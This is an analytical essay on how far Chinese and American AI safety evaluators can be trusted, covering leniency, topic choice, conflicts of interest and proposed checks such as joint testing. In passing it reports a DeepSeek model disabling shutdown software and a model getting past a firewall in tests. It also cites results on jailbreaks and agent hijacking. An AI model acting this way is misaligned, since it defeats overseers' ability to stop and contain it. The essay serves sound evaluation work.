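The Chinese model looks riskier in 11 of the 16 comparisons and the Western model in three, with two ties. Including the test of changing o4-mini's opinion would add two cases in which the Western model looks riskier, though only narrowly for Gemini. On these figures, the laboratory's scores don't favour Chinese models.

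Three pairs are too few to prove much, however. A model that refuses few biology requests will probably refuse few chemistry requests too, so the 16 comparisons aren't independent. It is safer to count each pair once. In all three, the Chinese model looks riskier more often than its counterpart. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all three going the same way would be 2 × (½)³, or 25%.

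A more serious problem than the number of pairs is that a worse score for the Chinese model doesn't rule out leniency, because the true result could be worse still. If Qwen-2.5-72B had really refused only 40% of the openly dangerous biology questions and the staff had raised the figure to the published 59.6%, it would still be far behind Llama's 92.9%. The comparison makes it unlikely that anyone skewed the scores enough to reverse the usual order, but smaller adjustments could go undetected.

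Detecting those requires a second evaluator. CAISI's CyBench score for R1-0528 was 10.5 points higher than the laboratory's, which on its own could mean either leniency towards DeepSeek or weak testing of every model. Results from both institutions for one American model would separate the two explanations:

leniency = (CAISI's score − laboratory's score for the Chinese model) − (the same difference for the American model).

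If the laboratory had also scored an American model about ten points lower than CAISI did, the difference between the two gaps would be close to zero, and the fault would lie with the laboratory's method. If its score for the American model had matched CAISI's, the ten-point gap on DeepSeek would look suspicious. This comparison is not yet possible because the two institutions have not tested the same American model. They would also need to repeat the tests a few times to rule out chance.

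### Fair scores on a favourable choice of topics

An evaluator can score every answer correctly and still mislead readers through its choice of questions. R1-0528 did very badly in CAISI's tests of jailbreaks and agent hijacking, but the laboratory's account of the model mentions neither topic.

This doesn't show that anyone avoided the topics on purpose, though the effect on readers is the same either way. The laboratory's definition of frontier risk excludes hijacking for models from any country, and CAISI published its comparison two months after the 2025 report.

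Clark also noticed that the laboratory published no test of whether models follow Communist Party doctrine, though many Chinese companies run such tests. A state-backed institution may have found the subject awkward in front of foreign readers. Leaving it out also kept the report from marking American models down for failing to repeat Chinese government positions, which would have made its safety scores useless outside China. Asia Society finds that Chinese regulators still focus mainly on information security and content. The laboratory's choice to test hacking, biology and self-replication therefore suggests that its staff weren't simply following the regulators' priorities.

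### The same questions for CAISI and Fangcun AI

CAISI's national interest is easier to document than the laboratory's. The announcement of its DeepSeek results by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* says the evaluation called Chinese models "adversary AI". CAISI was also acting on instructions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* explains that President Trump's AI Action Plan requires federal testing of frontier AI from China, partly to gauge the balance of global competition.

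That purpose affects how officials present a number. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5 solved about twice as many CyBench challenges as R1-0528. Lutnick treats results like this as evidence that American AI is ahead, but on the laboratory's scale, the same score would put GPT-5 well past the yellow line for helping attackers. Readers can use the figure to compare how useful or how dangerous the models are without adopting either side's description of it.

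CAISI has nevertheless published results that don't suit its government's message, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to public hijacking attacks. CAISI's private benchmarks are a weakness because outsiders can't rerun them, but keeping the questions secret also stops developers from training on them.

American policy may make CAISI's choice of subjects more one-sided. The US think tank CNAS (2026) wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of every advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of release. Fast warnings would help companies about to install a model. But three days leave little time to find a mistake in the test setup, and reports on Chinese models alone would not give readers a fair comparison.

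Fangcun AI has the weakest government ties of the three, though its core members come from Tsinghua. According to The Straits Times, Fangcun says it received no money, free computing or non-public access from DeepSeek for its tests of V4.1 Flash. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest for this evaluation, but without non-public access Fangcun could see only what any customer can see through DeepSeek's public interface.

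Fangcun's commercial position creates a separate conflict of interest. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a growing market in which Chinese firms sell safety services to AI companies. Fangcun is developing products too, and its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times that the industry increasingly needs third parties as intermediaries. Striking results bring such a company attention, but a very hostile one could put off future customers. Li's remark that the problems weren't specific to DeepSeek may be correct, but a company that hoped to work with DeepSeek one day would also have a reason to say it.

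| Question | Shanghai AI Lab | CAISI | Fangcun AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The Chinese state, in large part; details unclear | The US government | Private company; no money from DeepSeek, by its own account |
| Conflict of interest | Develops rival models and has a role in promoting Chinese AI | Belongs to a department that promotes American AI | Could sell services to developers |
| Access to Chinese models | Public weights and paid interfaces | Public weights on its own servers | DeepSeek's public interface |
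| Has it published awkward results? | Yes, on Qwen and DeepSeek | Yes, on GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking | Yes, on DeepSeek disabling shutdown software |
| Can others repeat the tests? | Many of them | Those on public benchmarks | Only with Fangcun's test materials |
| Does a bad result bind the developer? | No | No | No |

Every evaluator in the table has conflicts of interest, but the conflicts differ, which makes agreement between evaluators useful. The laboratory and CAISI have opposite national interests, so when both find that R1-0528 is weaker at hacking than the best American models, or that Chinese models refuse fewer biology questions, national bias can't easily explain the agreement. The Cognitive Revolution reports a similar match between Concordia AI and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a safety research group. Both rank OpenAI and Anthropic first on safety, followed by the other American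 developers and then the Chinese ones.

### Which safeguard answers which doubt

If the laboratory published its agent software, prompts and complete logs, outsiders could check its scoring for mistakes and manipulation. They could see whether MiniMax-M2.1 really got past a firewall in 2026, and whether Qwen's and Claude's agents had the same chances. For attacks on real software, the laboratory could withhold the few details that would help a criminal and show them only to a trusted reviewer.

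Joint testing would address the suspicion that an evaluator tries harder with foreign models than with domestic ones. The laboratory and a Western institute could each choose two models from the other's country. They would agree on the limits, run every test separately and then compare scores, which would supply the figures missing from the formula for leniency. Zhou has proposed that countries recognise one another's evaluation results, but other governments would have little reason to agree before seeing an exercise like this.

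Outside replication serves the same purpose without requiring diplomacy, at least for open-weight models. It works best soon after publication, while people still use the models. But it can't reveal tests that the laboratory ran and never reported, or correct a narrow choice of topics. To address those problems, the staff would have to publish the models, risk areas and thresholds they plan to use before testing. Readers would then immediately see an unexplained gap, such as DeepSeek's absence in 2026.

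In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues for building such checks without waiting for political trust. Dong recommends replicable third-party tests and notes that cryptography can prove that something happened without exposing a model's weights or data. The laboratory could use a simple version of this now. Before testing, it could publish a digital fingerprint of its test plan, keep the plan secret, and release it with the results. Anyone could then confirm that the plan matched the fingerprint, and companies wouldn't know in advance which tests to train for.

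These measures would not change who funds the laboratory or appoints its director, but they would make both matter less because readers would have to take less on trust. The conflict of interest over the Intern models would separately require an outside evaluation against the same thresholds, which the laboratory could arrange without waiting for another government to agree.
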